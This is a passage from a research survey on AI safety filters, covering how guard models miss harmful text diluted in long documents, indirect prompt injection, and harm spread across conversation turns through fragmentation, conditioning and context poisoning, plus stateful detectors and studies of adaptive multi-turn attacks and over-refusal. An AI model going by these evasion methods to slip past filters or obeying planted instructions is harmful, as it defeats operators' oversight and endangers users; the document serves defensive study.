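She and colleagues' test paired a harmful request with harmless documents. A long file can instead contain one harmful passage among many harmless pages. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models on this problem in *LongGuard*. They took harmful and harmless texts from 17 benchmarks and surrounded each with enough Wikipedia passages to reach a set length, from about 250 to about 32,000 words. The average miss rate rose from 24% at the shortest length to 75% at the longest.

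The table shows five of the guard models, using the strict setting for Qwen3Guard.

| Guard model | Miss rate, 250 words | Miss rate, 4,000 words | Miss rate, 32,000 words | False-positive rate, 250 → 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 16% | 19% | 31% | 19% → 20% |
| PolyGuard | 8% | 13% | 50% | 33% → 22% |
| Qwen3Guard | 12% | 20% | 67% | 15% → 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 17% | 30% | 68% | 11% → 5% |
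| Llama Guard 3 | 34% | 74% | 86% | 8% → 2% |

For four of the five models, false positives fell as misses rose, which resembles the shift towards "safe" in She and colleagues' results. But the models differ greatly, and gpt-oss-safeguard missed less at 32,000 words than Llama Guard 3 did at 250.

To test whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues filled the same space with copies of the harmful text. The share of harmful items caught then fell by about 18 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. Dilution by harmless text therefore explains most of the loss. In six of the models, attention to the harmful passage when computing the verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the preference for "unsafe" over "safe" weakened along with it.

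Much shorter documents can cause the same problem. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots to translate 94 hateful texts. They put one harmless news passage before each text and two after it, each 250 to 350 words long, and placed one of four filters in front of the chatbot. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 translated the hateful text.

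| Filter | Hateful text alone | With news passages | With news passages, filter checks 300 words at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5% | 89% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 96% | 17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 76% | 3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0% | 5% | 1% |

These are attack success rates per text for the filter and chatbot together. Because GPT-5.2 sometimes declines, each filter's miss rate must be at least as high as the figure shown. The comparison also favours the Moderation API, since Chu and colleagues had selected only harmful texts that it flagged.

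Checking the material in pieces works well in both studies. Chen and colleagues split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the input, and blocked the text if any piece was unsafe. This raised the average F1 of six guard models on their main test from 65% to 82%, with the largest gains for the models that had done worst. A second method, strengthening the parts of the model that attend most to harmful passages, raised average F1 to 76% and added little overhead, but it requires access to the model's internals.

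Checking a file in pieces introduces errors of its own. A file of 32,000 words contains about 64 pieces of 512 words, and if each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 47% of harmless files would trigger at least one. Chen and colleagues' main test probably understates the false-alarm rate, because they had already discarded any Wikipedia passage that a set of guard models flagged. F1 also improved when they used real chats, computer code or Chinese text as filler, so the method isn't limited to English encyclopedia articles. But He, Zhai and Sun found in *Prompt Overflow* (2026) that a filter can miss harm spread across a long input if it truncates the input or checks it piece by piece.

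### Harmful content quoted for a legitimate purpose

Whether a filter should block a message depends on both the pasted content and what the user asks the chatbot to do with it. Suppose three people paste the same threatening post into a chatbot. A moderator asks which rule it breaks, the person it threatens asks how to report it, and someone who wants a more frightening version types "make this more forceful." A filter that scores only the post must give all three the same verdict. A filter that scores only the typed request would pass the first two, but it might also pass the third, because the same words could refer to a job application.

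Filters often fail to make the distinction, drawn from philosophy of language, between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) links this failure to many misclassifications of posts that quote hateful or false claims in order to rebut them, and reports that teaching models the distinction helps. The paper also notes that researchers often build harmful-content datasets by searching for keywords common in harmful posts. A classifier trained on such data can end up detecting the topic rather than what the writer says about it.

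Researchers disagree about the right verdict. Chu and colleagues count a translation of a harmful text as a failure, and cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. In contrast, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) includes translating a question about how to make a toxic gas among its examples of legitimate requests, and counts a refusal as an error. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studies requests to rewrite hateful text in neutral language, where toxic input is expected and doesn't by itself justify a refusal. All three mainly examine chatbots' responses rather than filters, but anyone who labels data for a filter faces the same choice.

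Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of material being translated. Translating a question about a poison doesn't give anyone the means to make it, but translating instructions might. The purpose of the request probably matters less when the information itself is dangerous than when the danger lies in the attitude the text expresses, as with insults and threats. For example, a moderator who needs to know what a hateful post says can't do the job if the platform blocks the translation.

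A test needs separate labels for a text's wording and its purpose. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) distinguishes explicit language, harmful orientation and neutral reporting, and studies them using four moderation datasets. With only one "harmful" label per text, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a filter had recognised a threat or only threatening words.

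### Instructions inside the material

A document can be dangerous even if it contains no hateful or violent language. For example, someone might hide an instruction in a web page for the chatbot to forward the user's private files. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction comes from a third party through material the chatbot processes. The user may have made an innocent request, such as asking for a summary.

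Filters for harm categories such as hate and violence aren't designed to detect instructions embedded in documents. In one of Microsoft's examples, a document directs the chatbot to announce a security breach on a company's blog. The announcement would pass an ordinary harm check, so Microsoft offers a separate classifier, Prompt Shields, which checks users' prompts and documents separately. The document check covers, among other things, attempts to obtain data, commit fraud, spread malware or make the chatbot unusable.

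Many harmless documents also contain instructions. An email may ask a colleague to send a report, and a security course may quote a malicious instruction as an example. To classify these correctly, the filter has to determine whether the instruction is addressed to the chatbot. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, runs Meta's small Prompt Guard 2 classifier on every response from an external tool. If the classifier flags a response, a short notice replaces all of it. This keeps a malicious instruction in the response from reaching the agent, but a false alarm blocks an entire harmless document.

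A guard model is vulnerable in the same way as the chatbot because it is also a language model with the document in its prompt. Misleading text in the document could therefore change the filter's verdict directly.

### Images and user-made characters

A text filter depends on another program to transcribe or describe an image, so it inherits that program's mistakes. If a user uploads a screenshot of an abusive message and the program extracts the words but not the layout, the filter loses the signs that someone else wrote them. An image classifier doesn't need a transcript, but if it examines only the image, it can't tell whether the user wants help dealing with the abuse or wants the chatbot to write more of it.

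Character descriptions differ from documents because they can affect every later answer. They may also be ambiguous in isolation, since "cruel and manipulative" could describe the villain of a detective story. Studies of how such descriptions or images change a separate filter's verdict seem to be much rarer than studies of documents. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes an early approach at Chai, a company whose users create chatbot characters for one another. Users chose keywords and a picture for each character. Before releasing a character, Chai fed it thousands of logged conversations and ran an automatic classifier on its replies. Chai discarded characters that the classifier rated insufficiently safe, and a separate image classifier blocked unsafe pictures.

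This handles ambiguity sensibly by testing what the character does rather than how its description sounds. It can still miss behaviour that appears only in conversations unlike the logged ones. Lu and colleagues report that the share of sexual, violent and similar words in Chai's conversations fell after major updates. Those updates also changed the underlying model, so it is unclear how much the character screening contributed.

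Filters that detect prompt attacks could easily block descriptions of ordinary fictional characters. Microsoft lists role-play as a class of attack in Prompt Shields, and its definition includes giving the chatbot human qualities such as emotions and opinions, which nearly every fictional character has. A company that runs a role-play service would need to measure false positives on harmless descriptions before using such a filter.

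### Separating the request from the material

The simplest way to stop harmless passages from shifting the verdict is to classify the request without them. This would remove every flip from She and colleagues' input test, which uses the verdict on the query alone as its baseline. However, the filter could not judge a request such as "rewrite this so that people believe it", whose harm depends on the material. A separate check of the material can find harmful passages but not the reason the user supplied them. The operator can add a third check of the request and material together, but this brings back the mixed context that caused the flips. If the operator blocks whenever any check returns "unsafe", the false alarms from all the checks also add up.

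Separate checks on the request and the supplied content work best when the application receives the two separately. Uploaded files and retrieved pages arrive as distinct objects, so a developer can keep them apart from the request. When a user pastes text into a message, a program has to estimate where the pasted text begins and ends, and an error could put part of the request into the content or part of the content into the request.

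Marking provenance means keeping everything in one prompt but labeling where each piece of text came from. Microsoft tells developers to put special tags around documents in its documentation for the classic version of the Foundry platform. The documentation lists checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the latest user message. For tagged documents, it lists only optional checks for embedded instructions and for whether the documents support the answer. The tags therefore help with malicious instructions, but the documentation doesn't describe using them to distinguish a quoted threat from a new one.

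Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy for the chatbot. The current version does this by encoding them. Microsoft reports that in experiments with OpenAI's GPT models, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of embedded instructions from over 50% to below 2%. That result measures how the chatbot handles documents, not how accurate a filter is. Encoding also makes documents longer, which raises the cost and can push large files over the input limit.

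Labels help a guard model only if it has learned to use them. Kanwat (2026) found in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* that special boundary markers mostly added little benefit beyond training, and that the training protected against known forms of misleading text but not against an adaptive search.

Training on mixed context could address all three problems if the examples cover enough combinations. Developers would need harmful requests with harmless documents, legitimate requests about harmful documents, and harmless requests with documents that contain malicious instructions. They would also need harmless versions of each, or the filter might learn to block anything that comes with a long attachment. Tests are beginning to include such cases. *AprielGuard* (2025) evaluates its guard model on harmful content hidden in long, otherwise benign material. But training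 can't resolve a disagreement about the labels. A filter trained to Chu and colleagues' standard would block some of the translations a moderator needs.

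## How harm can be spread over several turns

A safety filter that checks each turn separately can pass every turn of a conversation that, as a whole, breaks the operator's policy. The user doesn't need a misspelling, a pretext or a misleading document. Many acceptable answers may be harmful when combined, or the chatbot may concede a little more each time without any single turn reaching the filter's threshold.

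### A definition in terms of scores

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation and define it with two scoring functions. A session consists of turns t₁ to tₙ, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's answer. The function g scores a turn from 0 to 1 using that turn alone, and its threshold is τ. The function G also uses everything that came before the turn, and its threshold is θ. A session shows accumulated risk if it meets three conditions:

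- The session as a whole violates the policy.
- max g(tᵢ) < τ, so every turn passes when the filter sees it alone.
- max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some function G, so a filter that used the history could catch it.

Here is an invented session that violates the policy, with τ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6. The example calculates G as 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gᵢ), which treats each turn's score as an independent chance of harm.

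| Turn | Score of the turn alone (g) | Score with the history (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The highest score for any single turn is 0.35, so the filter that scores each turn separately passes the whole conversation. The score that includes the conversation history crosses its threshold at turn 4.

The third condition is weak because it only requires that some suitable G exists, and a function that gives every turn a score of 1 would qualify. To be useful, G must also stay below θ in harmless conversations, which the formula above does not guarantee. If every turn of a harmless conversation scores 0.05, the combined score passes 0.6 at turn 18 just because the conversation is long. For this reason, Mishra and colleagues test their detector on harmful and harmless sessions with the same number of turns.

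The definition also depends on the turn filter g. A better filter might catch turn 4, and then the same conversation would no longer count as accumulated risk. If every turn scores close to zero, no formula for combining the scores will help, and the filter has to take the earlier text as input.

### Five ways for risk to build up

Mishra and colleagues distinguish five ways that harm can be spread over several turns. In fragmentation, the user splits a prohibited request into small questions that each have an acceptable answer. Suppose a school's chatbot is allowed to give writing advice but not to write essays. A student asks for an outline, then for a good opening sentence, then for a way to connect two points. After twenty turns, the student has an essay without having asked for one.

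Aggregation leakage also depends on combining answers, but here the combined answers let someone infer something sensitive about a person or organisation. For example, a newspaper's chatbot might have to keep its restaurant critic's identity secret. A user asks where in the city the critic lives, which languages the critic speaks and when the column began. Hundreds of people fit each answer, but perhaps only the critic fits all three.

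Behavioural conditioning makes a chatbot more likely to comply. For example, the user of a puzzle app asks for the solution and is refused, then asks for a hint, then for a slightly bigger hint, and thanks the chatbot each time. The tenth hint contains the solution. An input filter could easily miss this, because the user's messages hardly change and the evidence is in the chatbot's answers.

In intent drift, the purpose of the conversation changes. For example, a library user might ask how the loan rules work, then which exceptions exist, then how staff check them, and finally how to keep a book without anyone noticing, with each question following naturally from the one before.

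In context poisoning, the user first places misleading material in the conversation. For example, the user pastes in an invented rule that lets the library's chatbot cancel any fine, and several turns later makes an ordinary request to cancel one. Instructions in a document can mislead a chatbot through the same weakness, but here the false rule stays in the history and can affect many answers.

Mishra and colleagues present the taxonomy as a starting point and have not established that the types are mutually exclusive or that annotators would agree on them. A real conversation could easily show several at once. The distinctions still help in deciding what information a filter has to keep. To detect fragmentation and aggregation leakage, it needs the content of earlier answers, though their order hardly matters. It can detect conditioning and drift only from the order of the turns. For context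 poisoning, it has to track who wrote the rule the chatbot is following.

### What happens to models under persistent pressure

The recent measurements of safety over many turns cover models' trained refusals and safety instructions in the prompt, but not separate filters. They still indicate what the model behind a turn-level filter may do as a conversation goes on.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models. One copy of each model answered as the assistant, while another copy played a user who kept pursuing a fixed harmful objective. The objective was either specialised medical advice, such as dosing, or information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled every answer as safe or unsafe.

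The researchers measured depth by counting messages from both sides, so a conversation of depth 11 contains six answers and one of depth 101 contains 51. In the short conversations, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the researchers scored every branch of the resulting tree. They repeated this with ten random seeds. They sampled 2,500 long conversations for each model and objective. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 4 labelled safe.

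| Model and objective | First answer | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These figures are shares of answers at a given depth, not shares of conversations. If each turn were an independent attempt with the same chance of success, the share of unsafe answers would be the same at every depth. It rose steeply, so the number of attempts can't explain the result by itself. Either the conversation history affected the assistant, or the simulated user got better at asking.

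Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard 4 label the simulated user's messages too. As the long conversations went on, it labelled more of these messages safe while the assistant's answers kept getting worse, so the decline can't simply be due to more openly harmful requests. However, a message like "go on to the next step" looks harmless and can still advance the user's objective. They make the same point about indirect wording, and say they have not shown that length or history caused the decline.

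The exact percentages are uncertain. In the short experiment, each row covers only 20 answers (two first answers from each of ten seeds), so a score of 100% is compatible with a true unsafe rate above 10%. The judge is also a guard model, and Llama Guard 4 was the input filter whose verdicts changed most when She and colleagues added harmless passages. A long hostile conversation might affect the judge's labels too. The lowest figure, 15%, comes from medical advice, where the line between a safe and an unsafe answer is harder to draw than for weapons. The study tested only two objectives, so it shows that a large decline can happen but not how common it is.

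An, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is Local*, tested agents that operate a phone through its graphical user interface (GUI). The protection was a short safety instruction in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model. The researchers prepared 43 harmful cases, such as reading out someone else's personal details, each with a screenshot. They turned these into 172 single requests and 86 chains of four turns. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the agent had advanced the harmful aim, and two researchers then reviewed every verdict.

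The table gives the attack success rate per single request and per complete chain.

| Model | No safety instruction: single request | No safety instruction: chain | Safety instruction: single request | Safety instruction: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 76.7% | 79.1% | 37.2% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.7% | 53.5% | 23.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1% | 62.8% | 14.5% | 34.9% |

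With the instruction in place, chains succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than single requests against all three models. For Claude and GPT, the gap was about as large without the instruction, so it isn't evidence that the instruction wears off during a conversation. The instruction lowered the success rate against Claude by 10 points on single requests and 9 on chains, and against GPT by 26 and 28. The benefit fell sharply only for Qwen, from 40 points to 21, but Qwen's rate without the instruction was already so high on single requests that it had little room to rise on chains.

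A chain also gives the agent four chances to fail. Four independent requests, each with GPT's 14.5% chance, would produce at least one success about 47% of the time, more than the 34.9% for chains. The 20-point rise could therefore occur without any effect of the history. This comparison doesn't rule out such an effect, because the turns of a chain are neither independent nor equally direct. An and colleagues also warn that the two measures aren't interchangeable.

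They also compared requests with a stated harmful aim to requests with a concealed one. Without the instruction, neither kind succeeded consistently more often, but with it, concealed requests succeeded 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points more often across all three models. The smallest gap amounts to only three requests out of 86. People who spread harm over several turns seldom state their aim, so a safeguard that depends on a stated aim is poorly suited to stopping them.

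Unlike these models, a filter that scores each turn alone is unaffected by the length of the conversation. It gives the fortieth message the same score it would have given that message at the start, and it misses harm spread over several turns because it can't see the other turns. A filter that reads the whole conversation can see them, but it may overlook harm among many harmless turns, as guard models did with long documents in *LongGuard*.

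### History or more attempts

Researchers disagree about why attacks over several turns succeed more often than single messages. One explanation is that the conversation history weakens the safeguard, because once the model has accepted a premise or complied with a small request, its next answer tends to be consistent with that. The other is that extra turns give the attacker more attempts and more feedback, which would help just as much if each attempt were made in a new chat.

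If multi-turn attacks work because of the accumulated conversation history, shortening or restarting the conversation should help. If they work because the attacker learns from the chatbot's replies, the attacker can open a new chat for each attempt, and even a filter that checks whole conversations will check only one attempt at a time. The operator would then have to connect the attempts through the user's account.

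Many comparisons can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of conversation history. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% with a single message, and attributes the difference to both feedback and an erosion of the model's defences. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer to separating the two effects because it compares single-turn and multi-turn versions of the same harmful aims, with one attempt each. The multi-turn versions succeeded more often, which supports the history explanation. However, a different method generated the single messages, so they may just have been less effective prompts.

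Other results suggest that multi-turn attacks succeed partly because they make more attempts. When *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave several multi-turn methods the same limits on turns and retries, some lost much of their advantage. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study of one AI agent attacking another, peak success rates were similar for single messages (73%) and conversations of up to three turns (77%).

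The best evidence that an attacker does not need the target model to retain the conversation history comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model, the defender, performs a task such as reviewing code or taking meeting notes. A second model, the attacker, controls part of the material and tries to make the defender break a rule, for instance by revealing a password. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and receives its earlier attempts, the defender's responses and feedback from the scoring program. The defender starts each round with no record of the previous ones.

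Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests. Depending on the defender, attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests in the first round and had succeeded in 7.9–16.8% by round 15. (In the ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3–19.0%.) The overall rate was 5.1% by round 5, 9.0% by round 10 and 11.4% by round 15, and it was still rising when the contests ended. The defenders never saw any accumulated history, so it could not have weakened them.

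Jain and colleagues separated the two remaining factors, the number of attempts and feedback, in three scenarios. They gave every attacker up to 15 attempts but let only half of them see what had happened before. Attackers with this information succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none. Feedback evidently mattered more than the number of attempts. The result depends mostly on one attacker, Opus, which achieved 11 of the 13 successes. Two of the 13 are also debatable because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired.

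The researchers then tested the effect of giving the defender a memory. They used two sets of instructions for the attacker, one written for separate sessions and one for a single continuing conversation, and ran each against defenders with and without memory. The table shows the attacker's successes per contest.

| Attacker's instructions | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
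| For separate sessions | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| For one continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

In the top row, memory cut the success rate by almost half, contrary to the history explanation. Perhaps a model that remembers earlier attempts recognises the next one more easily. But nearly all of the reduction came from the note-taking scenario, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, successes fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. In the bottom row, successes were more common with memory, but there were only ten in total, too few to be sure of the difference. Two of the four combinations also gave the attacker a false description of the defender's memory, which may have led it to choose poor tactics.

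Feedback alone can raise an attacker's success considerably, even against a model with no memory. It is still plausible that the conversation history also makes a model less safe. The strongest evidence for this is the steep rise in unsafe answers in Salmani and Lewis's study, but their simulated user had feedback too. The history may matter more when someone is gradually drawing out dangerous instructions than in Jain and colleagues' scenarios, which mostly involve leaked data and manipulated decisions.

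### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A controlled test would fix the number of attempts and independently vary whether the chatbot keeps the conversation history and whether the attacker sees the earlier answers. The table lists what could contribute to success in each case.

| | Attacker sees earlier answers | Attacker doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot keeps the conversation | Attempts, feedback, history | Attempts, history |
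| New chat for every attempt | Attempts, feedback | Attempts |

Comparing the rows would measure the effect of the history, and comparing the columns would measure the effect of feedback. Jain and colleagues' two control experiments cover the bottom row and the left column, but on different sets of scenarios. Neither tests a chatbot that keeps the conversation history against an attacker who can't see its answers. A full test would run all four cases on the same scenarios and give the attacker an accurate description of each case.

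Removing the conversation history also removes information the chatbot may need to comply. If the last message is "now do the same for the second part", a chatbot that sees only that message can't comply, however weak its safeguards are. Testers would therefore need a control in which one message contains all the relevant information. If that message succeeds as often as the conversation, spreading the content over several turns doesn't make the attack more effective. Testers would also need to put the request after a harmless conversation of the same length to find out whether length alone has an effect.

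Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, measured how much conversation history successful attacks need by rerunning only the later messages in a new conversation. On average, about half of the original messages were enough to get equally far. An attacker who already knows what to ask can therefore omit much of the earlier history, though some of it usually still matters.

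To learn about a filter, testers would also have to record its score at every turn. If harmful answers become more common while an input filter's scores for the user's messages stay level, the model's behaviour has changed and the filter has not compensated. If the filter's scores fall as the conversation gets longer, even though the messages are equally harmful, the filter itself has become worse at detecting harm.

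### Long conversations without an attacker

Safeguards can also fail people who aren't trying to get past them. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company acknowledged that its safeguards work in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported. In an OpenAI example quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support*, ChatGPT may correctly mention a suicide hotline when someone first expresses intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

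OpenAI described failures of its filters as a separate problem. ChatGPT had sometimes shown content that the company meant to block, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was, and OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Lowering a threshold would help catch a single message that scores just below the current one, but would do much less for a conversation in which every message looks harmless.

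A person in distress doesn't study each answer to find a better way of asking, so the feedback explanation hardly applies. Each new message is still another chance for a mistake, but in OpenAI's example the model handles the subject correctly at first and gets worse later, which fits the history explanation better. The example is based on what the company has seen in its own product, so it is useful evidence that the problem occurs, but it doesn't isolate the cause as a controlled test would.

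A week after the August statement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. According to The Decoder, the company later reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives the most detailed results on requests that seem ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. Missing that change in meaning is a somewhat different failure from the one in the August example, where the model recognised the danger at first but later responded badly. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in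 cases of harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The same update deals with risk that builds up over separate conversations, which even a filter that reads one whole session would miss. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make a later, harmless request look dangerous. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes, but it tested this on everyday chats. Mistaken caution is more likely to affect people who discuss distressing subjects for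 ordinary reasons, such as counsellors and novelists.

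## Filters that read the whole conversation

A safety filter can detect harm spread over several turns only if it has information about earlier turns. It can keep the last few turns, the whole transcript, or a score that it updates after each turn. Keeping more lets the filter detect more patterns, but it takes more computing power and means the operator stores more of people's private conversations.

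### Four designs compared

The table compares four designs on a conversation of 40 equally long turns, with a verdict after each turn. Processing one turn once counts as one unit of work.

| Design | Kept between turns | Units of work over 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Latest turn only | Nothing | 40 |
| Sliding window of four turns | The last three turns | 154 |
| Full transcript | The whole conversation | 820 |
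| Running score | A few numbers, sometimes a list of facts | 40 |

A filter that checks only the latest turn needs the least computation. It is also the most private, because the operator can delete the filter's copy of the text as soon as the check is done. It can still stop a conversation that ends in an openly harmful request, but it misses any harm that depends on combining turns.

A sliding window joins the latest turn to the few before it and classifies them as one text. A window of four turns could catch a request that the user split between neighbouring messages. It would miss a false rule the user pasted in ten turns earlier, and it could miss gradual drift, because any four consecutive turns of a slowly changing conversation look much alike. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a person who comes up at turn 5 and again at turn 45, which a short window treats as two unrelated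 mentions.

A filter that reads the full transcript processes everything again after each turn, so a conversation of *n* turns takes n(n + 1)/2 units of work. The operator can avoid much of this by saving the guard model's calculations for unchanged text, but the saved calculations take up memory for every open conversation. The privacy risk is highest when another company runs the guard model, because the operator has to send it the whole conversation. The filter can in principle detect any pattern within a session, but the guard models in *LongGuard* missed far more harm in long texts than in short ones. The filter also can't detect harm that someone spreads over several sessions, because it reads the transcript of only one.

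A running score needs only the new turn and a small record of the earlier ones. If that record is a few numbers, it reveals little about the user. But a filter that detects leaked personal details has to record which details the chatbot has given out about whom. Such a record could be more sensitive than the transcript, because it gathers scattered facts under one name. Once the operator deletes the text, the filter can't recover anything it didn't record.

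### A running score made of three signals

Mishra and colleagues' detector runs alongside an ordinary turn filter. After each turn, it computes a session score from three signals, each meant to catch a different kind of accumulated risk.

Semantic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose. A small language model converts the user's stated purpose and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The drift at turn *t* is

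drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

where e₀ is the embedding of the original purpose and eₜ is the embedding of the current summary. The result is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. This should rise when the user's intent changes, but it also rises when someone finishes planning a holiday and asks for a soup recipe.

Accumulated information measures how much the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. A program finds names and details in the answers and gives each detail a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. For each name, it multiplies the total weight of the disclosed details by the square of the share disclosed. It then adds the results and divides the sum by the largest possible total weight.

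Squaring the share makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. If the conversation concerns one person with six possible details of equal weight, the signal is (3/6)³ = 0.125 after three disclosures, 0.58 after five and 1 after all six.

The compliance gradient measures whether the chatbot is refusing less often. The program labels each answer as a refusal or not, fits a straight line through the labels from the last six turns, and reverses the sign of the slope. The signal is high if the chatbot refused three times and then complied three times. If it complied every time, the signal is zero, however harmful the answers were. An attack that takes only three turns may end before the line has enough points to show a trend.

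With the default weights, the session score is

score = 0.35 · (drift / 2) + 0.45 · information + 0.20 · σ(κ · gradient)

where σ squeezes the last signal into the range from 0 to 1 and κ controls how sharply it responds. When the score passes its threshold, the operator can warn the user, ask for confirmation, switch to a more cautious model or end the session.

#### Why the weighted sum failed

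The researchers tested the score on 240 generated sessions of eight user turns each. Half were harmful, and the rest were harmless sessions matched to them in topic and length. The weighted sum reached an AUROC of only 0.598, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful sessions, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

Within that overall figure, the score was almost perfect on fragmentation and behavioural conditioning, but it ranked most of the aggregation sessions backwards. The harmless aggregation sessions were about well-known people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, whose names the extraction program recognised easily, while the harmful ones were about invented people, whose names it often missed. The signal therefore responded more to recognisable names than to private facts, and it could easily do the same on a real service when someone asks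 for help with history homework.

On a larger set with five types of attack, a search for better weights raised the AUROC from 0.523 with the defaults to 0.784. The best weights reduced the score almost to a single signal, with 95% of the weight on the compliance gradient and none on drift. Even that signal is questionable, because it relies on a list of phrases typical of refusals. Its verdicts agreed with Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 samples.

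#### The learned version

CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small recurrent neural network of about 52,000 parameters. After each turn, it receives eight numbers:

- the three signals
- the length of the answer
- the turn number
- the count of newly mentioned names
- the probability that the answer is a refusal
- the turn filter's score

The network updates an internal state and estimates the probability that the session is unsafe. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn to give slight drift more weight when disclosures are also increasing.

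A network like this can easily learn shortcuts, such as treating long sessions as harmful. To discourage that, the researchers trained a second component to predict the session's length from the main network's internal state, and adjusted the main network to make that prediction harder. A variant does the same for the type of attack.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini reword the templates behind the sessions without changing anything else. The table shows the AUROC before and after the rewording.

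| Detector | All sessions | Fragmentation | Conditioning | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 → 0.569 | 0.985 → 0.971 | 1.000 → 0.981 | 0.159 → 0.336 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 → 0.829 | 0.959 → 0.417 | 1.000 → 0.895 | 1.000 → 0.867 |
| CRA-Net, attack-type variant | 0.919 → 0.919 | 0.534 → 0.735 | 1.000 → 0.996 | 1.000 → 0.979 |

CRA-Net had evidently memorised some of the templates. The variant's overall score didn't change, but it had been close to chance on fragmentation from the start. Neither version detects unfamiliar attacks well. When the researchers trained the variant on four types of attack and tested it on the fifth, its AUROC averaged 0.647 and fell to 0.259 when fragmentation was the type left out of training.

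GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the full transcripts, scored 1.000 on both versions of the test, so the transcripts contained enough evidence to separate the sessions perfectly. The weighted sum lost much of that evidence by reducing each turn to a few numbers.

### A general guard model with the full transcript

Mishra and colleagues also tested the detectors on 972 sessions from outside their own benchmark. The 750 harmful sessions are gradually escalating attacks from the CoSafe collection, which they describe as human-written. The 222 harmless ones are real chats from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations users chose to share. Every session has three user turns.

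Llama Guard 3-1B scored 0.695 on the full transcripts. CRA-Net, trained only on generated sessions, scored 0.919, and its variant scored 0.929. A 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which the researchers had not trained on any of their sessions, scored highest at 0.997.

#### Are the scores inflated?

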